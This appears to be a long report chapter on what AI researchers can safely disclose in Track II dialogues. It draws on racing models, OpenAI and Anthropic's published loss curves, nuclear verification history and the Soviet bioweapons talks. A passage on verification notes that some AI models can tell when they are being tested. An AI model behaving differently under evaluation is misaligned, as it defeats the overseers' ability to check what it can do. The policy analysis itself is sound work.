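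The parameter *m* is decisiveness, meaning how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1, which is a tenth of what a state would gain by abandoning all precautions, gives it a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and over 99% at *m* = 50.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change the result, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer below about *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it.

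They use the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 to illustrate the close race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and was not hurrying its own satellite. After the launch, the gap was small and publicly known, and an American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The examples are tidy, with one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so they show that the mechanism is possible but are weak evidence of how often it operates.

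AI is hard to place on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one in predictable steps, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching through many ideas for one that works. AI development involves some of both. The result also depends on the gap not provoking the weaker side. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

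Both models also make simplifications that matter for Track II meetings. They treat each competitor as a single actor maximising expected utility, as Guest and Williams note, whereas a country's AI effort is a collection of companies and ministries that often disagree. And they compare a world in which everyone knows everything with one in which each side knows only about itself. A leak at a meeting gives one side partial information of uncertain quality about the other. Neither model covers that case, so I would not use either to decide what to put on an agenda. Guest and Williams reach a similar view, and they consider national security a much stronger reason to worry about disclosure than racing is.

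### Overestimating a rival

False information may be the worse problem, because a lab or government that overestimates its rival will race against capabilities the rival does not have.

The US-Soviet missile race is the best example that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States responded by building faster. By 1961, when it discovered that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

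The wartime atomic bomb project is a partly similar case. The American government did not know how far Germany had got toward building a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

True information about a state's capabilities lowers a rival's estimate that is too high and raises one that is too low. Correcting an underestimate can start a race, as Sputnik did, so it matters which mistake is more common. Guest and Williams guess that states tend to overestimate, because security agencies plan for the worst case. They also give evidence against their guess. ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and some people describe AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as China's "Sputnik moment".

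Meetings could make participants' estimates of each other's capabilities more or less accurate. Claims are hard to check in a live conversation, and someone who hints at an impressive secret project may be showing off. But organisers of Track II dialogues often say that correcting misconceptions is a main benefit. Guest and Williams leave the question open and suggest debriefing participants afterwards in case they formed a skewed impression.

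### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

In late 2026 two American companies deliberately disclosed information about their models' capabilities. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a record of the company's progress in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that developers use this measure of progress to agree on shared safety standards. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, answered with a curve of Anthropic's own progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he described this as responding in kind and noted that labs rarely share such data.

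The measure is perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss. A model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions produce a lower number. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 when models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

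Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Outsiders drew conclusions from the graph within days. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. The graph also showed that a stronger internal model existed.

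Anthropic's article also revealed more than a curve. The next day, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, highlighted the article's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. This may interest a Chinese developer short of advanced chips more than the loss figures do, because it suggests how much a company can achieve with limited computing power.

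The curves are a poor measure of who is ahead, though. Kaplan compared them with an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家 reported that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. Companies are even harder to compare with each other because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. In terms of the racing models, the two companies revealed a lot about their own progress but less about the gap between them.

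A Track II participant should not take this as permission to be equally frank. A senior executive at each company decided what to publish, in fixed wording, after weighing the possible harms, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure within two weeks. An employee who answers an unexpected question over coffee has not gone through that process. Even if a company consents to disclosure, its government may have its own reasons for wanting the figures kept private.

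OpenAI also wanted to know how many precautions its rivals were taking, which both racing models assume a competitor can work out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. A dialogue could help labs tell each other about their precautions, but listeners can infer a lab's capabilities from its precautions unless every lab takes the same ones.

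## Nuclear precedents: sharing safety without sharing weapon designs

Nuclear scientists had to work out how to discuss precautions without describing weapons long before AI companies did. Their best-known unofficial forum is Pugwash, a conference series named after the Nova Scotia village where twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in 1957. Everyone attended as a private individual, but the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) note this imbalance in *International AI safety dialogues* and expect a similar one in AI meetings between Americans and Chinese.

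Those ties could be useful. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in many later exchanges, gives the example of missile defence. He writes that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would fail against a determined enemy and set off an arms race. Two senior Soviet scientists later helped persuade their government, which contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nobody had to explain how an interceptor worked to make that argument. Safety devices are harder to discuss, because someone eventually has to say what the device does.

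### Locks against unauthorised use

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The earliest links were fairly simple switches with short codes, added to existing weapons. Later versions were part of the weapon's electronics. They shut down after too many wrong codes, and a thief could not bypass them without taking the weapon apart.

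The United States first wanted these locks for its own weapons in Europe, some of which stood ready for use by allied forces. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962, his *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands. So even a device this close to being purely for safety had something like a capability externality, because with locks Kennedy could put more weapons near the front.

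A Soviet officer who fired a weapon without orders could start a war, so Washington had a reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, talked about the American locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where anyone could pick up the idea. The administration gave up little secrecy by doing this, because Kennedy's order required extra money from Congress, and it would have been difficult to ask for it without saying roughly what it was for.

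Pugwash's role is harder to establish. Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser whose memorandum Kennedy attached to his order, had gone to the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, so the people who could have discussed locks privately knew one another. This shows that they had an opportunity to share the idea, but not that they did, and after the speech there was hardly any need to. It is also unclear how much difference any of this made. The Soviet Union did lock its weapons, but it had its own engineers and its own reasons to worry about disobedient officers, so it might have done so without American help.

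Bucknall and colleagues say the sharing happened because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops the point about simplicity in *Keep your enemies safer*. A competent engineer needs only the general idea of a simple device to build it alone. With a complex one, the recipient needs long, hands-on help from people who know how the lock connects to the warhead, and they can't give that help without talking about the warhead. Working that closely also requires scientists on both sides to have built up enough trust beforehand.

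A later Chinese request loosely fits this argument. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). American links had become much more elaborate by then, so Ding's argument would lead us to expect a refusal. But the officials cited the treaty, not complexity, and their reading of it was debatable, since the treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state and its ban on helping others make weapons concerns countries without them. Distrust of China would explain the refusal about as well as Ding's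 argument does.

The Chinese scientists' request for help with locks also revealed that China probably lacked good ones. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues drew several inferences of this kind from their contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, they said they thought China might by then have got help with locks from Russia. They also concluded that China had apparently not designed its warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point would produce no significant nuclear yield. A hostile government could have exploited these weaknesses, which the Americans had learned about through friendly conversations about safety.

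### Seismometers near the test sites

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because American weapons laboratories argued that the Soviet Union could hide small underground explosions among earthquakes. Monitoring stations inside the country would have helped detect them, but the Soviet government found the system the United States wanted too intrusive. In 1963, the two governments settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

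Twenty years later, private groups got the stations built. At a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences with a personal connection to Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that Moscow might let outsiders monitor tests. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had a similar idea and wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev. The Soviet foreign ministry found the proposal unacceptable. Cochran was ready to give up when Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested trying the Academy instead.

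A workshop in Moscow in May 1986 compared three proposals. Two needed the Reagan administration's cooperation, which was unlikely, so the NRDC's proposal went ahead with parts borrowed from the others. The NRDC and the Academy agreed on three stations around the main test site in each country. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet site.

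The sensitive information here was mainly the size of each country's explosions, which both governments kept secret in many cases. Seismologists estimate it from the strength of the shaking, with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the explosive yield and *b* is about 0.75 for large explosions in hard rock. The constant *a* depends on the local rock and on how well it carries the waves. From outside the country, Americans had to guess at it, and a mistake of 0.3 in *a* throws the estimated yield off by a factor of 2.5. Instruments near the site can improve the guess by recording earthquakes and ordinary background noise. They tell nobody how a warhead is built, and when the Americans began recording there were not even any Soviet explosions to measure, because Gorbachev had suspended testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February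 1987.

Von Hippel thinks the project probably had more political impact than the testing moratorium itself, because it showed, before the two countries concluded their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its territory. He helped arrange the project and may overrate its impact. But the two governments followed it in 1988 with the official Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit that experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

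Velikhov and other Soviet scientists wrote a book arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat American space-based missile defences with cheap countermeasures. They relied on descriptions of the weapons in American magazines and on simple physics calculations. Angry citizens still wrote letters demanding that the government prosecute the scientists for revealing Soviet plans. The government ignored the letters, and the book helped to persuade Gorbachev not to build a matching system. An AI researcher who uses only published papers may therefore still be accused of leaking secrets.

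### Measuring a Soviet warhead

In the next joint project, American scientists got much closer to a weapon. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let them put a radiation detector against a missile launch tube on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. Neither government had knowingly let foreigners bring such a good detector so close to one of its warheads before.

The NRDC and the Soviet Academy organised the experiment to find out whether inspectors could detect nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Cochran led the American group, whose best instrument was a germanium crystal that measures the energy of each gamma ray that strikes it. Plotting the number of rays at each energy gives a spectrum with peaks characteristic of particular isotopes. Uranium-235 has a strong peak at 186 kiloelectronvolts, and plutonium-239 has one at 414. The group found both isotopes, the essential ingredients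 of a nuclear weapon, and calculated that the instrument could probably have identified them from four metres away.

The peaks also contain information about the object around the material. Heavy metal absorbs low-energy gamma rays more readily than high-energy ones. Suppose a single isotope emits rays at two energies, in a known ratio *R*₀. After they pass through a layer of thickness *x*, the detector sees the ratio

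*R* = *R*₀ exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)*x*)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the rates at which the layer absorbs the low-energy and high-energy rays. With invented values of 1.5 and 0.5 per centimetre, a ratio twenty times smaller than expected means that the layer is about 3 centimetres thick. Other peaks show how much plutonium-240 is mixed with the plutonium-239, which indicates how the country made its plutonium. A patient analyst with a good spectrum and some knowledge of bombs can rule out a lot of designs.

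How much this matters in practice is debatable. The American group concluded that an inspection like theirs does not reveal detailed information about a warhead's design. A weapons laboratory, which would know better what to look for, might learn more from the same data. The Soviet hosts also controlled the conditions. They chose the ship, told the visitors which tube held the only nuclear missile on board, and kept the missile inside it. The launcher was unshielded and above deck, which made detection easy.

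*The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes a cruder instrument that Soviet scientists also tried, a neutron detector that picked up the warhead from a helicopter. A neutron count reveals much less about what is inside an object than a gamma-ray spectrum does, so it suits a host worried about exposing secrets but is less useful to an inspector who suspects a decoy.

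The United States government opposed the experiment. At a summit in December 1987 it had reluctantly agreed to a joint study of how to verify sea-launched cruise missiles, but according to Cochran it had then done nothing. He thought officials feared that the findings would weaken their position in the arms reduction talks. In 1991 the two presidents removed tactical nuclear weapons from their ships through parallel pledges, without inspections. The experiment probably had a slower influence, through the people who took part. Steve Fetter, one of the American physicists on the *Slava*, later spent five years in the White House science office under President Obama, according to the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026).

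Engineers later found a better solution than trusting visitors not to study the spectrum. They put the detector and a small computer in a sealed box, called an information barrier. The two sides agree in advance on a few questions, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the plutonium exceeds a certain mass. The computer works out the answers from the full spectrum, then erases the data. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each question. American, Russian and international experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, which planned for inspections of material from dismantled weapons.

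In Coe and Vaynman's model, an information barrier lets a state tolerate more monitoring, which makes some previously impossible agreements possible. It also means that the two sides argue about the box instead of the warhead. The host needs to be sure that the box has no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector needs to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a green light for any object. Both want to be the last to examine the box, but only one can be. Experts have suggested using simple, well-documented electronics and building many identical boxes, so that the inspector can pick one at random to take apart and another to use. This helps, but the two sides have to design the box together, which takes years.

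### A glossary with Chinese scientists

The US National Academy of Sciences has a group for such conversations, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). It began meeting a Soviet counterpart in 1981, and von Hippel believes that its discussions of anti-satellite weapons helped persuade the Soviet Union to stop testing them in 1983. CISAC has also met Chinese scientists for decades, mostly to discuss nuclear weapons but sometimes biological issues. The Chinese side includes people from the weapons programme. One participant was Hu Side, who headed the China Academy of Engineering Physics, where China designs its warheads.

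In 2008 the two groups published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. Some terms raised problems beyond translation. *Weishe*, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, can also suggest coercion, so a Chinese reader might take an American statement about deterring China as a threat to coerce it. Scientists can explain a difference like this without mentioning any weapon. Guest and colleagues suggest that bringing experts together to write a glossary may be a good basis for cooperation on AI safety. In 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty published their own glossary, with China leading the work, although there is no proof that the earlier one inspired it.

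In 2020, Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy expert, reviewed several Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues with China. In Hecker's summary, Roberts found that the dialogues had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and vocabulary, but had not produced lasting policy changes or done much to reduce distrust. The National Academy's talks with China, however, survived the political crisis that ended exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

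### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

Chinese scientists had visited Los Alamos since 1978, mostly to see its basic physics and energy research, and their hosts kept them out of classified areas. In 1994 the State Department approved a programme to connect American weapons laboratories directly with Chinese nuclear institutes. These were government laboratories working under official authority, so the exchanges were closer to Track I than the others described here.

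The two sides wanted different things from the programme. After a visit by Hecker's group in October 1994, the Chinese weapons academy suggested topics that included laser fusion, shock waves and computational physics, which are respectable scientific fields but also useful for designing nuclear weapons. The State Department limited the programme's first steps to nonproliferation and safeguards, meaning ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Six American agencies supervised the contacts. In June 1998, after several workshops, the partners spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to combine safeguards technologies in a single system.

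Safeguards were very easy to separate from weapon design, since seeing how to seal a storeroom or weigh its contents doesn't teach anyone to build a warhead. But Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting material and related tasks. The academy wanted to work on fundamental science, and Hu said candidly that cooperation would let China improve its science base more cheaply. An American official could reasonably have seen that as a reason to refuse.

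Hecker found the academy's scientists friendly and surprisingly open. But on 7 October 1994, while the American visitors were at its headquarters in Mianyang, the academy conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling them.

In 1995, a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information about seven American warheads. The information was detailed for one of them, the W-88, which is carried on submarine missiles. Notra Trulock, head of counterintelligence at the Department of Energy, became convinced that it had come from espionage and lax security at the laboratories. He was a leading witness for a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, which had started by investigating transfers of missile and space technology. The committee's report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had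 stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next generation of missiles.

In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged Lee with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but never with giving them to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The *New York Times* later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

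Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for getting some important facts wrong, drawing unwarranted conclusions and not making clear how much China had learned from spies and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several warheads. It also concluded that this had probably helped China speed up parts of its programme by concentrating on promising approaches. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no modernisation of China's deployed forces that it could attribute to the theft. It also asked for a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, noting that they might be valuable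 for safety and nonproliferation.

The rebuttals therefore do not rule out espionage. According to Hecker, however, nobody has ever proved the sensational claim about Los Alamos. He is not a neutral judge, because he ran the laboratory for eleven years, including the period under suspicion, but the dates partly support him. The informant came forward in 1995, and the programme's workshops and joint projects began only in 1996 and 1997, so they can't have been the source. The dates do not rule out ordinary visits as the source, since those had been going on since the 1970s.

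Hecker's own explanation of China's success creates a different problem for defenders of exchanges. He argues that China was much more interested in "how" the Americans built up and ran scientific institutions than in "what" they had built. Returning scientists had learned how American laboratories tie experiments to computer codes and check the codes, and the weapons academy rebuilt itself along similar lines. Hecker says this sort of knowledge can last forever, while information about a particular weapon soon goes out of date. If he is right, excluding weapon designs from the agenda protected the less important secret. But much of the American approach was in the open literature, and thousands of Chinese students learned the scientific culture at American universities, so it is hard to say how much the laboratory visits added.

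China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox Report. The report had also hurt the reputation of China's own weapons scientists, because many Chinese people believed it and concluded that their scientific heroes were thieves. When Hecker tried to restart the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and no one sent the letter. Some cooperation returned through civilian institutes, which helped secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Meanwhile, China's weapons academy kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, apparently on science closer to weapons than anything the State Department had allowed.

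Universities and non-profits took over part of the work. Hecker moved to Stanford and met many of the same Chinese experts there and in Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the 2014–2020 programme, which covered protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism among other topics. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and two Chinese organisations held another Track II meeting on nuclear security, at a training centre near Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official engagement on the subject has stalled, according to NTI (2026).

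### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Someone planning an AI dialogue can draw two practical tests from these cases. The first is whether a participant can explain the safety idea without describing the system it protects. The early locks and the safeguards pass this test. The second is whether one side can check the other's claim without learning how the system works. The seismic stations pass this one, and a gamma-ray detector probably passes only with a barrier around it.

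Many AI safety methods fail the first test because they are not separate parts. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and an engineer can describe it without revealing how the bomb works. Developers often make an AI model safer by changing the same weights that make it useful, as they do when they train it on human feedback. Drawing on the history of the locks, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, but might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. RAND also concludes from the case that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. These lessons are in some tension, since engineers who discuss only reporting procedures may not build the kind of trust that Ding thinks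 complex technologies require.

The second test is even harder for AI, because a dangerous model has no equivalent of a gamma-ray peak. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at the same energies whoever owns it, and it cannot behave differently during an inspection. A model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give it, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Researchers are working on AI verification, but before using a sealed box with a green light, the parties would have to agree on what it should check, and "dangerous" is much harder to define for a model than "contains plutonium" is for an object.

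AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. Governments owned the warheads, and their secrecy laws told weapons scientists fairly clearly what they could not discuss. Most frontier models belong to private companies. A company's lawyers may treat something as a trade secret that no official has ever considered, and an official may worry about something the company has already put on its website. AI researchers in unofficial dialogues therefore mostly lack the kind of rules that former government scientists could rely on at Pugwash meetings.

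The rules may also change after the conversation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that precautions that seem sufficient at first may stop being sufficient once a technology's security risks become clear, citing early nuclear research as an example. By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, so an American who described a lock was not helping a beginner catch up. AI developers, by contrast, are still finding out what their systems can do, so participants can't always know whether a remark that seems harmless today will be seen as a leak in two years.

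## Biological precedents: dangerous descriptions and false assurances

Someone who knows exactly how an atomic bomb works still cannot build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and very few organisations can produce either. Biology has no comparable barrier, because many dangerous pathogens exist in nature and multiply by themselves, and hospitals and vaccine plants already own much of the equipment for handling them. A participant who describes a biological threat in enough detail may therefore do part of an attacker's work.

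This danger is usually called an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The forum post *Types of information hazards* lists the many types he distinguished, with his definitions. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea or some data, even if people already know about them.

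A meeting's organiser can catch most data hazards by reading the slides in advance. Ideas are harder to stop, because a participant can pass one on in a sentence. Checking that everything on the slides is public doesn't help against an attention hazard. A thousand published papers on pathogens may do no harm until an expert points out the three that worry her most. Sticking to published research is therefore weaker protection in biology than for AI training methods.

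A 1970 article in a US Army journal may have encouraged Soviet generals in this way. It speculated about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the article must have reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of Soviet biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, an article like that almost always meant that officials approved of the idea, so Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one. This is an inference, since the Soviet documents are still secret.

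Even in biology, the danger depends on more than knowledge. At a 1989 meeting, Soviet experts stressed how hard it is to turn a pathogen into a usable weapon, while the Americans thought that small quantities and fairly primitive equipment could have devastating results. In this respect, AI falls somewhere between biology and nuclear weapons. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, but someone who learns how to get around a released model's safeguards needs only an internet connection to do so.

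### Talks in a country with a secret programme

The 1989 meeting was part of a series run by CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences committee that also held the nuclear talks. Biological weapons were already on the agenda when CISAC met its Soviet counterpart in Washington in April 1986, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1986). That October, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist and president of Rockefeller University, led a specialised group to Moscow.

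Both countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but permits defensive research. According to the National Academy of Sciences' minutes of the Moscow meeting (1986), Lederberg said that defining forbidden work might be even harder than verifying that nobody was doing it. Medical research needs almost the same tools and training as weapons work, and a plant that breaks the treaty need not be much bigger than a legal laboratory. John Steinbruner, a political scientist from Brookings, concluded that controls would have to address intentions instead of capabilities, which he called a very big challenge.

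The Soviet Union was violating the treaty at the time. According to Zilinskas, it had decided around 1970 to build a large new programme that used genetic engineering to make pathogens more useful as weapons. The programme had a higher classification than even nuclear weapons, because it was illegal. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was one of the few people who knew its purpose, and he had used his influence with the leadership and with Smirnov to get it started. He also directed the Moscow institute where the two academies met, but he was abroad that week.

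Most of the Soviet scientists at the meeting were prominent civilian researchers, and many probably had little to hide. They told the Americans privately that this was their first time together as a delegation, and that it followed their first briefing on the subject. One participant, a political scientist, said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. In a memo written days later, Lederberg (1986) recorded that the man from the Ministry of Defence had said nothing throughout the meeting.

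The Americans did get some admissions from these talks. In May 1988 a senior Soviet epidemiologist admitted that his country had suppressed and distorted its health statistics. When an American complained that Soviet newspapers were blaming the US military for creating AIDS, the Soviet visitors immediately said that scientists knew this was untrue, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988). They could say so without revealing any pathogen research.

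Steinbruner's proposal for limits on dangerous material shows how much the two sides could discuss without revealing secrets. He suggested grouping pathogens by how deadly and contagious they are, and setting two thresholds for each group. A laboratory would have to disclose holdings above the lower threshold, and nobody could exceed the higher one without special permission. For the group he called "serious", the thresholds were 10¹² and 10¹⁵ infectious doses, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1989) record of a meeting in London that April. In October, a Soviet colonel objected that, by his estimate, this would allow 500 tons of anthrax. The next day, the head of a military medical institute in Leningrad told the participants that his staff produced nothing in large quantities, and Lederberg observed that even a one-litre limit would not restrict them.

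The proposal also carried an attention hazard. To sort the pathogens, the Americans had to explain to the Soviets, who were secretly making biological weapons, why some pathogens would make poor ones. The harm was likely small, though the Americans could not have known that at the time. They were working from a public laboratory safety handbook, and the Soviet programme probably knew more about the subject than they did.

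They handled another request more carefully. At the October meeting, two Soviet participants asked which countries the United States suspected of seeking biological weapons. Lederberg declined to say and told them governments should discuss this (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). The American side also refused to write a joint document, because its rules forbade joint conclusions and public accounts of the meetings. The minutes were supposed to stay private too, but the US National Library of Medicine has since put them online, with names.

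The visit to the Leningrad institute needed approval from the chief of the Soviet General Staff, and no foreigner had been inside before. The director said his staff did no classified work. The visitors stayed for four hours and saw a few laboratories, which looked primitive next to Ovchinnikov's institute. Everything they heard may have been true, because a state can house a secret programme in another building. Western governments learned much more when British and American intelligence officers questioned Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the Soviet programme, at length.

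### Tainted meat or a leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The United States suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts reviewed earlier satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. The roadblocks alone did not show which explanation was right, since Soviet doctors later said that police had been stopping vehicles to confiscate uninspected meat.

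For years Soviet officials gave out hardly any details of the outbreak. At the October 1986 meeting, Vladimir Nikiforov, a doctor who had treated the victims, lectured the visiting Americans for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. He and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, then answered questions for another two hours. Lederberg came away with "very little doubt" that they were describing their own experience of an intestinal anthrax epidemic. He thought it would be extremely imprudent for the American government to keep citing the outbreak as evidence of a treaty violation.

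Lederberg's memo was more careful on other points. He recognized that the doctors' evidence did not address what the army was doing in Sverdlovsk, and said that governments would have to pursue this at other levels. He also suggested interviewing survivors and questioning émigrés more closely. But he learned little about who fell ill, where and when. The doctors said they had no first-hand information on this, and the epidemiologist who did had just died.

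In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that a plant outside the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, that farmers had fed it to their animals, and that people had then sold the infected meat privately. They reported that 79 of the 96 patients had intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and that the other 17 had the milder skin form and survived. Only one child, a six-year-old girl, caught the intestinal form, and she survived. The doctors explained that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and that children ate their main meals at school, where the kitchens served only inspected meat.

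The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped to arrange the tour, found the account persuasive. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), he called it "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and urged Washington to review its own version. He also wanted further study of the autopsy material and interviews with survivors. When someone asked what the military site was for, Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister who had led the response, referred the question to the Ministry of Defence.

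Meselson kept asking to visit, and he got in after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team worked in the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a government list of the dead, notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It places 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and reports that three of the other nine lived in that strip.

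Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Some of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes near the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day and rarely did again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the compound on 2 April and drifted south. They could not say what the army had been doing there or what had caused the release.

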